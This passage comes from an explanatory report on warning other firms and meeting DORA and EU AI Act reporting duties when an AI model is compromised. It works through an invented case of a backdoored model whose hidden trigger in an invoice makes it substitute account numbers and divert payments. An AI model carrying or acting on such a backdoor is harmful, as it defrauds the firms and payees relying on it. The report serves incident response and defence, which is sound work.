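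| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Also tell suppliers, or publish the warning |

If a provider marks its whole warning AMBER+STRICT because the text includes the trigger, a software vendor whose product contains the model can fix its own systems but has to ask permission before telling its customers. The provider can avoid this by marking the main notice CLEAR and putting the trigger in a separate AMBER+STRICT annex.

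The protocol is a convention and has no legal force of its own. A member that breaks it may lose the other members' trust or its membership. The label does not prevent a court or a supervisor from demanding the document.

### What DORA allows

Some European banks might hesitate to tell competitors about their security problems at all. Article 45 of DORA, the EU's technology-risk law for financial firms, makes clear that they may. It lets financial firms exchange information about cyber threats, including signs of an attack, attackers' methods, security alerts and tools for configuring systems. The exchange must meet three conditions:

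- It aims to make financial firms more resilient, for instance by raising awareness of a threat or limiting its spread.
- It takes place within a trusted community of financial firms.
- It follows an arrangement that protects sensitive information, with rules of conduct that respect business confidentiality, data protection and competition policy.

The arrangement must define who may take part and, where appropriate, the roles of public authorities and technology suppliers, so the community can admit the provider of an AI model. A firm must notify its supervisor when it joins or leaves, but Article 45 does not require it to report each exchange. Firms that share warnings must still file any mandatory incident reports.

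Article 45 does not mention AI models, but a backdoor that diverts payments is plainly a cyber threat. The article's main limitation is that it covers sharing only within a trusted community of EU financial firms, which excludes 240 of the 300 firms in the invented case. It does not help a bank that wants to warn a retailer about the model. It also gives the bank no immunity if the warning turns out to be wrong.

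### Arrangements made for AI

Since a model can serve many industries, an industry's own information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) covers only some of the model's users. Governments and AI companies have started or proposed several cross-industry arrangements, but some of them deal with flaws that AI finds in other software rather than with compromised models.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Covers a compromised model? | Can an inheriting firm join? |
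|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI playbook | Published January 2025 | Yes | Yes, by joining CISA's partnership |
| AI-ISAC | Planned; no known launch date | Probably | Undecided |
| AI and cybersecurity coordination group | Announced July 2026 | No, only software flaws that AI finds | Only providers of essential services |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Signed March 2025; in use | Yes, for the most advanced models | No |
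| SAFE | Draft, published August 2026 | In part | Yes |

The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* is CISA's guide for partners in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC). CISA announced it as a guide to voluntarily sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems, which would include a backdoor. It also explains what CISA does with a report. The playbook followed tabletop exercises that explored how companies and governments could share such information, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. Firms that are not yet partners can ask to join, so on paper this is the best existing route for an inheriting firm in the United States.

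CISA's ability to handle a large case is less certain. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that the agency was trying to rebuild its depleted workforce. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had been absent from public discussion of the president's new task force on AI risk. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

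The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, which would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. Cybersecurity Dive expected it to help AI companies exchange information and brief the government, so that agencies could quickly alert businesses to threats, including vulnerabilities in AI models. An inheriting firm might then receive warnings without being a member. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA said the AI-ISAC proposal was still a "pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He gave no timeline and wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. The center does not appear to have launched since.

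The coordination group announced in July 2026 brings AI developers together with providers of essential services such as banks, hospitals and energy companies. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes its purpose as sharing information on software vulnerabilities found by advanced AI systems and avoiding duplicated work. That purpose does not cover a backdoor in one of the AI systems themselves. The group could still be useful in an emergency, because it includes developers of open models and some of the firms most likely to run them, and members who already know each other are free to call one another directly.

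The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, has an information-sharing agreement that covers the relevant threats but includes very few firms. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives data poisoning as an example of what members may share. They have already exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum plans to admit others, starting with more developers of advanced AI, but adding developers would not help a bank or a hospital.

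The agreement also restricts how members use the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, preparing incident response plans and finding weaknesses in a member's own systems, but not warning customers. If one member told another that a shared training dataset was poisoned, the second could check and fix its own models but might need permission before telling its customers what had happened. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* adds that the agreement concerns vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities unique to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. A backdoor in a small open model that thousands of firms use might not be covered.

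The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the most open of these arrangements. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which started in July 2026 and had more than 120 members by early August. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the draft invites firms that deploy models as well as those that develop them, and would admit government agencies as observers without control. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that BlackRock, Capital One and Visa had joined the alliance, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not. All three AI companies support Akrites, a project to coordinate repairs to open-source software, which Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* compares with SAFE. The leading AI companies were therefore cooperating more widely at that point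 on flaws in open-source software than on failures of AI itself.

SAFE was a response to AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, so its draft rules would have members report an AI system that enters a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a target after its operator suspects that it should not. Members would also report certain near misses. The payment backdoor does none of these things, since it changes an account number inside a system that the bank has allowed it to use. However, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says that incident reviews would extend to models and supply chains. Adding model tampering to the list of reportable events would make clear that members should report it.

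The proposed deadlines are better suited to learning from incidents than to stopping them. A member would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and Cybersecurity Dive mentions a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible data exposure. The confidential report to SAFE would be due within four business days, a preliminary public report within 30 days and an update on repairs within 90 days. If the provider in the invented case confirmed the backdoor at hour 72 and used all four business days, SAFE would receive the report at hour 168 at the earliest, two days after the newspaper's readers learned of the incident.

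Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that near misses will be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes them now (Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). For example, a bank has a near miss when it catches an altered account number before the money leaves. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* was still inviting comments on the draft in September, so firms that use models could ask for such cases to count.

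### Legal obstacles

A firm that reports a compromised model admits that it was running one. Customers who lost money could use the report in court, and a regulator could ask why the firm noticed so late. If the report is wrong, the provider may sue for the business it lost. Competition law is also a concern, because the members of a sharing body are often rivals discussing a common supplier. Exchanging facts about a backdoor carries little risk, but agreeing to drop the provider could look like a boycott, so each firm should make that decision alone.

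In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of the legal risk of sharing warnings. It authorises companies to share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with one another and with the government, and it protects specified kinds of sharing from lawsuits and antitrust claims. A description of the backdoor and its trigger would probably qualify as a threat indicator, because the Act's definition includes information that identifies a security vulnerability. The protection covers only the act of sharing, so it would not shield a bank from liability for payments that its model had already sent to a thief.

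The Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. A group of 35 industry associations is campaigning to extend it (DiMolfetta, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, 2026). The campaign includes banks and utilities and seeks to keep the protections in place until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The obstacle in the Senate is Rand Paul's demand that a long-term renewal include a largely unrelated provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul chairs the committee responsible.

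Sharing would still be legal if the Act expired, but more firms would probably ask a lawyer to read each report first, which is slow, and some would probably stop sending minor reports. In the FS-ISAC calculation above, this would correspond to a fall from one bank in ten reporting to one in fifty. Nobody has measured how large the effect would be. The groups that predict it would themselves benefit from the Act's protection, but their reasoning is plausible.

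Firms have a similar complaint about ANCHOR-CI, the set of councils in which the US government and operators of critical infrastructure have discussed threats since summer 2026. It replaced CIPAC, a council that the Department of Homeland Security had abolished more than a year earlier. CIPAC gave participants liability protections, so executives could discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure. ANCHOR-CI's charter omits these protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said that industry leaders had counted on the protections to talk candidly about vulnerabilities, and that the government must deal with the legal risks that keep companies silent.

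Officials defend the new councils mainly by saying that they include more people and subjects. Andersen said in February that CIPAC, which dated from 2006, had never focused explicitly on cybersecurity, and that its replacement would give a voice to operators who had no clear place before. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) lists councils for single sectors, groups of sectors, industries that fit no sector, and regions. That structure suits a shared AI model better than the old one did. But the officials Edwards quotes do not address liability, and a wider membership makes that omission worse because people are usually less candid in front of more strangers.

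ANCHOR-CI advises the department and would not itself send a warning at hour 72. It would help by settling beforehand who calls whom, which requires firms to describe where they were slow or unprepared last time. The government appears to accept part of the complaint. On 12 November its AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The discussion produced no new rule or legal protection.

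AI developers want legal clarity more than immunity. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director asked Congress for guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the government might have to make public what they share with it. Meserole also preferred strengthening existing channels to creating new ones. This makes sense for speed, but the existing channel among AI developers excludes every firm that only uses their models.

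The Forum also warns against designing a sharing body so that taking part triggers a duty to report to a regulator, because firms would then share less. SAFE has a related weakness, as it offers no formal protection to companies that disclose damaging details. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". That is weak evidence, because it describes the reaction of those the alliance had already approached, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the best-known incidents of the summer, had stayed outside.

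### Which of the 300 firms would hear nothing

Suppose that, besides the 45 financial firms in FS-ISAC, another 45 of the 300 firms belong to a sharing body for their own industry.

| Firms | In a sharing body | In none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU financial firms | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| All others | 45 | 195 | 240 |
| Total | 90 | 210 | 300 |

The 210 would include small lenders that never joined, and law firms, retailers and software start-ups whose managers may not know that sharing bodies exist. Most of them would still be warned in other ways. In the last version of the case, where the provider publishes a notice at hour 72, only 43 firms, all with downloaded copies, learn of the backdoor from the newspaper at hour 120.

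Suppose 13 of those 43 belong to a sharing body, which checks the notice and passes it on at hour 84. Five run the model as published and save 36 hours each, or 180 firm-hours in total. The other eight run derivatives and could save another 288 firm-hours, but only if the alert names their version or they have recorded which model that version came from.

The remaining 30 firms would not receive a warning from any sharing body, and would together use the model for 1,440 firm-hours without one. The arrangements made for AI would not change this, because the Forum does not admit these firms, the coordination group has another purpose, and neither SAFE nor the AI-ISAC is operating. The firms could ask to join the JCDC, but a firm that has not listed the models it runs is unlikely to think of doing so.

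Customers and suppliers may be the best remaining route to firms outside these bodies. A payroll company that runs a renamed derivative of the model probably has a bank, and the bank may well be in FS-ISAC. If the alert is labelled TLP:CLEAR, the bank can forward it to every business customer that sends it payment files and ask whether any AI model handles account numbers before the file reaches the bank. A customer can answer that question even if it knows the model by another name.

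## Incident reporting by financial firms under DORA

Warning other firms is voluntary, but the 60 EU financial firms in the invented case may have a legal duty to report. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires banks, insurers, payment companies, investment firms, crypto companies and several other kinds of financial business to report major incidents to the authority that supervises them.

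Few financial firms report major incidents often. The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), the three EU bodies for banking, insurance and securities markets, publish a yearly count. Their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) gives 3,383 major incidents, or 0.18 per firm. Banks averaged 0.57, or one report every 21 months. If an AI model were compromised, many staff would therefore have to report an unfamiliar problem through a procedure they have rarely used.

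### From detection to the final report

DORA defines an ICT-related incident (ICT stands for information and communication technology) as an unplanned event, or a series of linked events, that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. An incident is major if it has a high adverse impact on systems that support critical or important functions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* sets the thresholds for classifying an incident as major, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* sets the time limits and contents of each report.

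1. The firm becomes aware of the incident, which starts a 24-hour clock.
2. The firm compares the incident with the thresholds and decides whether it is major.
3. If it is, the firm sends an initial notification within four hours of that decision and within 24 hours of becoming aware. This describes the incident, the thresholds it met, the countries affected and how the firm found out. The firm has to state the origin only if it knows it.
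4. The firm sends an intermediate report within 72 hours of submitting the initial notification, even if nothing has changed. This adds the time the incident began, the attacker's techniques, the business processes affected and any indicators of compromise, such as file hashes. The firm must update it without undue delay, and in any case once normal business resumes.
5. The firm sends a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report, with the root cause, the remedy and the costs.

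Article 19 of DORA separately requires a firm to tell its clients without undue delay when a major incident affects their financial interests, and to say what it has done to limit the harm. This duty has no fixed deadline in hours, and an embargo agreed with the provider does not suspend it. In the payment case, the notice would also help the bank, because a client can ask the intended payee whether the money arrived, which the bank may be unable to see.

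### What makes an incident major

An incident is major if it affected a critical service and either involved malicious access that may lead to data losses or met at least two of the six thresholds below. The critical service condition covers incidents that affect systems supporting a critical or important function, or financial services that need authorisation. It also covers any successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the firm's systems. An incident affecting a model that prepares a bank's payments would meet this condition.

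| Criterion | Threshold | Would the payment backdoor meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, counterparties and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000; more than 30% of financial counterparties; more than 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions; or any client or counterparty of particular importance | Unlikely, if the attacker diverts only a few payments |
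| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients; a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; or a likely and material loss of clients | Possibly, after the newspaper story |
| Duration and downtime | An incident longer than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical function | Probably, on duration |
| Geographical spread | An impact in two or more EU member states | Possibly |
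| Data losses | Harm to data that damages the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements | Probably, once account details change |
| Cost | More than €100,000, before any recoveries | Possibly, since staff time and legal advice count |

The size thresholds would miss a thief who altered only a small share of payments. A bank that makes 50,000 payments a day would need more than 5,000 altered payments to reach the 10% threshold, and someone using a secret trigger has good reason to alter far fewer. The ESAs found that most major incidents in 2025 qualified through duration or downtime and through the number of clients, counterparties or transactions affected, which are criteria that outages typically meet.

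A backdoor can also qualify as a major incident through the combination of duration and data losses. Under Regulation 2024/1772, a firm measures duration from when the incident occurred. If the firm learns that the incident began before it was detected, it counts from the earliest record in its logs. A backdoor that began diverting payments three weeks before its discovery has therefore already passed the 24-hour threshold. "Data losses" include unauthorised changes that make data inaccurate, such as a substituted account number, even if the bank still has all its files.

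Two or more small incidents with the same apparent root cause within six months also count as one major incident if together they meet the test, and all but the smallest firms must check for such patterns every month. Suppose a bank recorded two misdirected payments as clerical errors and corrected each the same day. Each cost €60,000, and one involved a client in another member state. Neither was major alone, but together they cost €120,000 and affected two countries, so they meet two thresholds. The bank could connect them only after hearing about the backdoor, which is another reason to keep records of odd payments that seemed settled.

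### A poisoned model with no outage

Whether a poisoned model is a major incident when every system has stayed up depends on what the attacker has done with it.

| What the bank finds | Is it an incident? | Is it major? | What to file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger present, no sign of use | Probably not | No, unless the response disrupts service | Voluntary notice of a cyber threat |
| Trigger used, no visible loss | Yes | Unclear | An initial notification, to be safe |
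| Altered payments | Yes | Almost always | An initial notification |

In the first state, the bank has the compromised files but no evidence that anyone has used the trigger. A dormant backdoor probably isn't an incident under DORA, because the definition requires an adverse effect on data or services. How much the lack of evidence shows depends on the bank's logs, and a bank that kept none for the relevant weeks can't honestly place itself in this state.

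The bank's response may cause a reportable incident. If the bank switches the model off and payments stop for three hours, the incident meets the downtime threshold. It becomes reportable if it meets one more, such as 10% of clients being unable to pay or €100,000 in overtime and replacement software. A supervisor would probably count the interruption even though the bank chose to switch the model off, because the discovery that prompted the decision was unplanned. This could tempt a bank to leave the model running, but a thief with access to the payment system would be worse than having to file a report. A tested fallback would let the bank switch the model off and keep payments running.

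The second state is the hardest. Suppose the logs show that the trigger arrived in an invoice and the model changed the account number, but a routine check stopped the payment. The bank has had an incident, because the change damaged the integrity of its data. It has probably also met the duration threshold, if the trigger was first used more than a day before the bank removed the model. It is less clear whether the incident meets a second threshold, because a blocked payment may not have damaged any business objective and the costs may be small.

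Much then depends on whether using the trigger counts as unauthorised access. The recitals to Regulation 2024/1772 state that malicious, unauthorised access to systems supporting critical functions should always count as a major incident, and that the criteria should cover intrusions whose effects are not yet known. An attacker who can make a bank's model rewrite payment instructions has, in substance, gained access to the bank's systems. But the attacker did not break in, since the bank installed the model itself and the trigger came through the same channel as every other invoice. The regulation does not define access. The argument for calling it access is close to conclusive if the trigger makes an agent run the attacker's commands on the bank's machines, as in Zhang's experiments, or if loading the model file installs malware. It is weaker for a bank that uses the online service, since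 the altered model runs on the provider's computers.

A bank that is unsure whether an incident is major should report it. Regulation 2025/301 lets a firm reclassify an incident from major to non-major, so a cautious report is easy to correct, whereas a missed deadline is not. Media coverage meets the reputation threshold, so a bank that had met only the duration threshold could have a major incident when the newspaper story appears at hour 120. A bank that the article does not name could dispute this, because the test is whether the *incident* has been in the media, and the article is about the model.

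The third state fairly clearly meets one threshold. Money has gone to the wrong account, which harms the integrity of the bank's data and its basic business of paying the right person. If the first altered payment was made more than a day before the bank stopped the problem, the incident also meets a second threshold, for duration. If only one payment of €200 was diverted, the damage to business objectives might be in doubt, but checking several months of payments could easily cost more than €100,000.

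### When only a voluntary notice applies

A bank in the first state may tell its supervisor about a "significant cyber threat" if the threat meets three conditions. First, it could affect critical functions, other financial firms, suppliers or clients. Second, it has a high probability of materialising, at this firm or another. Third, if it materialised, it could affect critical services, or meet either the threshold for clients and transactions or the threshold for geographical spread.

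The probability that the threat will materialise is likely to be the only point in dispute. The regulation directs firms to consider the attacker's capabilities and intent, and someone who has planted a trigger to redirect payments has shown both. A firm that has removed the model can still submit a notice, because the threat remains at other firms. The notice, which has no deadline, describes the threat, its potential impact, the thresholds it would have met and any steps the firm has taken, and it can include indicators of compromise.

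Filing the notice early could do a lot of good. If one bank filed at hour 100, its supervisor would have 20 hours before the newspaper story to ask other firms whether they run the model, including those with downloaded copies. The supervisor might not act that fast, and some banks will prefer not to invite questions about a problem they have already removed. Notifying the supervisor is optional, but even firms that don't do so must, where applicable, tell clients who may be affected by a significant threat how they could protect themselves, under Article 19.

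### Two banks and their deadlines

A firm must submit its initial notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident. If it classifies the incident as major more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, only the four-hour limit applies.

In the original version of the invented case, one bank uses the online service and hears from the provider at hour 96. The other runs a downloaded copy and reads about the backdoor in the newspaper at hour 120. Suppose each bank then takes 14 hours to classify the incident.

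| Step | Bank told by the provider | Bank that reads the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes aware | Hour 96 | Hour 120 |
| Classifies the incident as major | Hour 110 | Hour 134 |
| Initial notification due | Hour 114 | Hour 138 |
| Outer limit of 24 hours | Hour 120 | Hour 144 |
| Intermediate report due, if the bank notified at the deadline | Hour 186 | Hour 210 |
| Final report due | One month after the latest intermediate report | One month after the latest intermediate report |

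The first bank's notification is due six hours before the outer limit. If the bank notified earlier, its intermediate report would also be due earlier, because the 72-hour period starts when the bank submits the notification.

The second bank would probably take longer than the first. A newspaper article may lack the version numbers and dates that the provider's message can give, and the bank first has to find out whether it runs the model at all. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for threats to the EU financial system as a whole. Its *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) describes the difficulty, even in normal times, of knowing where and how a financial institution uses AI, since it may be in customer interfaces, internal agents or links with third parties. If the second bank needed 30 hours, it would classify the incident at hour 150 and have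 until hour 154 to notify its supervisor. The supervisor might therefore not hear from it until 40 hours after the first bank's deadline.

The rule for late classification can give a firm more time to notify if it decides later. If the first bank decided at hour 119 that the incident was major, it would have one hour left to notify, but if it decided at hour 121, it would have four. The 24-hour limit therefore does not bind a firm that is still undecided when the time runs out. This is reasonable, because a firm shouldn't have to guess, but a supervisor will want to see what the firm was doing in the meantime. A firm that cannot meet a deadline must tell its supervisor by that deadline and explain why.

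The start of awareness can also be unclear. At hour 96 the first bank learns that its model has a backdoor. If it finds its first altered payment at hour 108, it could argue that it knew only of a threat until then, and that its outer limit is hour 132. Regulation 2025/301 does not resolve this. Counting from hour 96 is safer, since the bank knew from the provider's warning exactly what to look for.

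When a deadline falls on a weekend or a bank holiday, a firm may normally report by noon on the next working day. Banks, central counterparties, trading venues and firms that EU cybersecurity law classes as essential or important do not get this extra time for the first two reports. Supervisors can also withdraw it from other firms that matter to the financial system. If an initial notification is due at 10:00 on a Saturday, a bank must send it by then, but a small payment company outside these exceptions can wait until noon on Monday, 50 hours later. An attacker who activates a backdoor on a Friday evening therefore gains some time before supervisors have reports from all the affected firms.

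### What technology suppliers owe a bank

The bank's timetable starts only when somebody tells it about the backdoor, so its contracts with suppliers matter. Article 30 of DORA requires all of these contracts to cover data protection and to oblige the supplier to help when an incident involves its service, either free or at a price fixed in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also set notice periods and reporting obligations, including a duty to report any development that might materially affect the supplier's ability to deliver the service as agreed. It must also give the bank audit rights and a way out of the contract.

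DORA sets no deadline in hours for the supplier's notice, and the contract wording it requires doesn't clearly cover a backdoor. A compromised service may still run at the agreed speed and availability, so a supplier could argue that its ability to deliver was never in question. A bank's contract should therefore list tampering with a model's weights, training data or files as an event that requires notice, and set a time limit for that notice. If the provider in the example had been required to notify customers within four hours of confirming the backdoor at hour 72, the first bank would have known by hour 76. Working at the same speed, it would have had to notify its supervisor by hour 94. In the original example, it learned nothing until hour 96.

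A bank must still report an incident caused by a supplier's failure. Lëtzebuerger Journal's *Angesichts von Dora sucht der Finanzsektor nach Routine* describes an attack in July 2025 that left several thousand customers of Luxembourg's Post, including businesses, without phone and internet for almost eight hours. The next day, the country's financial supervisor published a sharply worded reminder of the rules on notifying incidents.

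A downloaded model may have no ICT third-party provider under DORA. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that any external company providing ICT services counts as one. DORA's definition of these services covers digital and data services provided on an ongoing basis. Someone who publishes a model for download has generally provided a file once, under a licence that disclaims liability. The publisher has no contract with the bank and owes it no notice under Article 30, but the bank still has to meet every reporting deadline.

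If a cloud company or software vendor runs the downloaded model for the bank, that company is the supplier, and the contract can require it to watch for warnings about the model and pass them on. A bank that runs the model itself could pay a specialist for the same service. Otherwise, it has to assign one of its own staff to follow the publisher's page, the model hub and the CVE records. This costs little compared with the licence fees the bank has saved, and without it the bank may learn of a compromise only from the newspapers.

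### One report for many firms

When one event affects many firms, each must normally report it separately and describe its own losses. The ESAs note that small banks in a group often share infrastructure, so a single failure can generate dozens of related reports. DORA lets a firm outsource reporting to a third party, though the firm remains responsible. Implementing Regulation 2025/302 also allows a supplier to combine the reports of several firms into one.

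Firms can report jointly only under strict conditions. The incident must originate with a supplier, and every firm covered must have classified it as major. The firms must also share a supervisor that allows their kind of firm to report jointly. The report has to list each firm by name and identification code. Suppose 40 of the 60 financial firms use the online service and answer to eight supervisors. The provider would need to file at least eight reports to cover them all, and it could include only the firms that had asked it to report for them.

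Joint reporting would save work but probably not time. The provider knows how the backdoor works, but only the firms can find out which payments were misdirected and whether they have met the thresholds. Each firm has its own deadline, so a provider that waited for the slowest of five firms might make the other four late. Joint reporting suits an outage better, because the provider can see when its service failed and for whom. For a backdoor, the provider would help more by sending all customers the same description of the cause to paste into their own reports. The 20 firms with downloaded copies have no supplier to file for them.

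### Whether any AI developer is a critical provider

DORA gives the ESAs direct oversight of technology suppliers on which much of the financial sector depends. They published the first list of these critical providers on 18 November 2025. The 19 companies on it include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. No specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is on the list. However, some of the listed companies develop models, and the large cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models, so a bank may get a model through a critical provider even if the model's developer is not on the list.

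Dedicated AI developers may soon come under direct oversight. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials meeting in Paris on 2 December expected this to happen as financial firms grow more dependent on these developers. In the meantime, the ESAs have asked the relevant critical providers how they identify and manage the risks from frontier AI, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models*.

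Designating a provider as critical would be of limited use when banks need to be warned of a compromise. Designation allows the ESAs to inspect the provider and recommend changes, but the provider's duty to warn a particular bank still comes from their contract. The ESAs could also overlook an important provider. *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (ESMA, 2025) explains that the ESAs started from the registers in which financial firms record their contracts for technology services. A model that a thousand banks downloaded without a contract might not appear in any of those registers. European finance could depend on its publisher without the ESAs knowing, and after a compromise the registers would not help supervisors find the banks that run the model.

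### How supervisors put the reports together

A supervisor that receives a report must pass the details to the ESAs and the European Central Bank (ECB), which alert authorities in other member states where the incident is relevant. An incident is relevant to another member state if its root cause lies there, or if it has a significant impact there on clients, on a branch or related firm, or on a supplier that serves other financial firms. The authorities share reports without anonymising them, which helps supervisors compare them but also means that more people learn about the backdoor while an embargo is still in force.

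Sixty reports about one model will be useful only if somebody notices that they concern the same model. Firms have to state the incident's origin in the initial notification only if they know it, and they don't have to provide indicators of compromise until the intermediate report. For the first bank in the example, the intermediate report could come as late as hour 186. A firm whose derivative of the model has a different name might not mention the original. Firms can make the reports much easier to link by putting the CVE ID, if there is one, in the initial notification, which has room for other relevant information.

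Report quality was uneven in DORA's first year. About 15% of the major incidents notified in 2025 had no final report by the ESAs' cut-off date in February 2026, and some firms had entered dates in the field for sums of money recovered. The ESAs planned to introduce automated checks in 2026. They also want to link incident reports to the registers of contracts, so that they can see when several incidents began at the same critical supplier.

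Incidents that begin at suppliers are already common. According to the ESAs, 29% of all major incidents in 2025, or about 980, came from a failure at a third party, which could be another financial firm or an infrastructure operator as well as a technology company. The ECB put the third-party share of cyber incidents affecting euro area banks at about one in five, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). Neither figure separates AI suppliers from the rest.

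Only 10% of the major incidents in 2025 concerned cybersecurity, which the ESAs take as a sign that firms' safeguards are working. That may be right for attacks that are easy to notice, such as floods of traffic that take a website down, which made up a third of the cybersecurity cases. But the low share is weak evidence about hidden tampering, because firms can only report what they have noticed. The ESAs themselves suspect that banks under-report payment-related incidents, and a bank that did not know its AI model had a backdoor would probably report the effects as a payment-related incident, if it reported them at all.

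The most serious cyber incidents, those that threaten financial stability, fall under the EU systemic cyber incident coordination framework (EU-SCICF). According to the factsheet *The Systemic Cyber Incident Coordination Framework* (2024), in normal times the authorities keep plans, contacts and procedures up to date and test them; in a crisis they share information, discuss the impact and look for ways to align their responses. A&O Shearman's *European Supervisory Authorities approve terms of reference* (2025) describes a forum of EU and national bodies that does the preparatory work, including arrangements for a separate group to manage the crisis.

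The invented case might never reach that level. Going by the ESAs' averages, DORA covers roughly 19,000 firms, so the 60 in this case are about 0.3% of the total. If they included a few of the largest payment processors, the authorities would have more reason to use the framework, but they would first have to recognise that the separate reports had the same cause.

Opinions of the framework's readiness have improved, though little public evidence supports them. The ESRB's *Compliance report on sub-recommendation A(1)* (2025) judged the preparations up to December 2024 "largely compliant" with its recommendation. But the ESRB was not fully convinced that the framework would work from January 2025, citing limited resources and too little involvement of national authorities. It also said that waiting for a crisis to find out whether the framework could function under stress was unacceptable.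 Its June 2026 warning described the framework as valuable and operational but did not mention any test. The framework's members are authorities, so even if it works well, a bank with a downloaded copy of the model would receive no alert from it unless the bank's own supervisor decided to pass one on.

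## Incident reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts the duty to report mainly on companies that supply AI, whereas DORA puts it on firms that use technology. The Act has one reporting duty for suppliers of AI systems with sensitive uses and another for developers of the most capable models, but only the duty on developers has much practical effect in December 2026.

### Two separate duties

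Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, a national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. Most high-risk systems are for uses that the Act lists as sensitive, such as selecting job applicants or scoring loan applicants. Others are safety components of regulated products such as lifts.

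Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and to national authorities where appropriate. Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), sets the deadlines.

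The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Because this definition covers AI systems rather than models, the code sets out its own list for models. The list covers the same harms and adds serious cybersecurity breaches.

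| | Article 73: high-risk systems | Article 55 and the code: most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread breach of EU law affecting people in several countries | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other listed harms | 15 days | 15 days |
| Time runs from | Awareness of the serious incident | Awareness that the model was involved |
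| Later reports | A complete report, if the first was incomplete | Updates at least every four weeks; a final report within 60 days of resolution |

These deadlines are outer limits. Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The code also covers cases where the provider only suspects the link "with reasonable likelihood".

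The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, treats an incident as a cause of harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened in the same form without it. The cause can be indirect, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. By this test, the payment backdoor causes the loss even if an employee approved the altered payment, because the money would otherwise have gone to the right account. The draft excludes harm caused by users' own unexpected errors, but a bank that processes an invoice containing the trigger is using the model normally.

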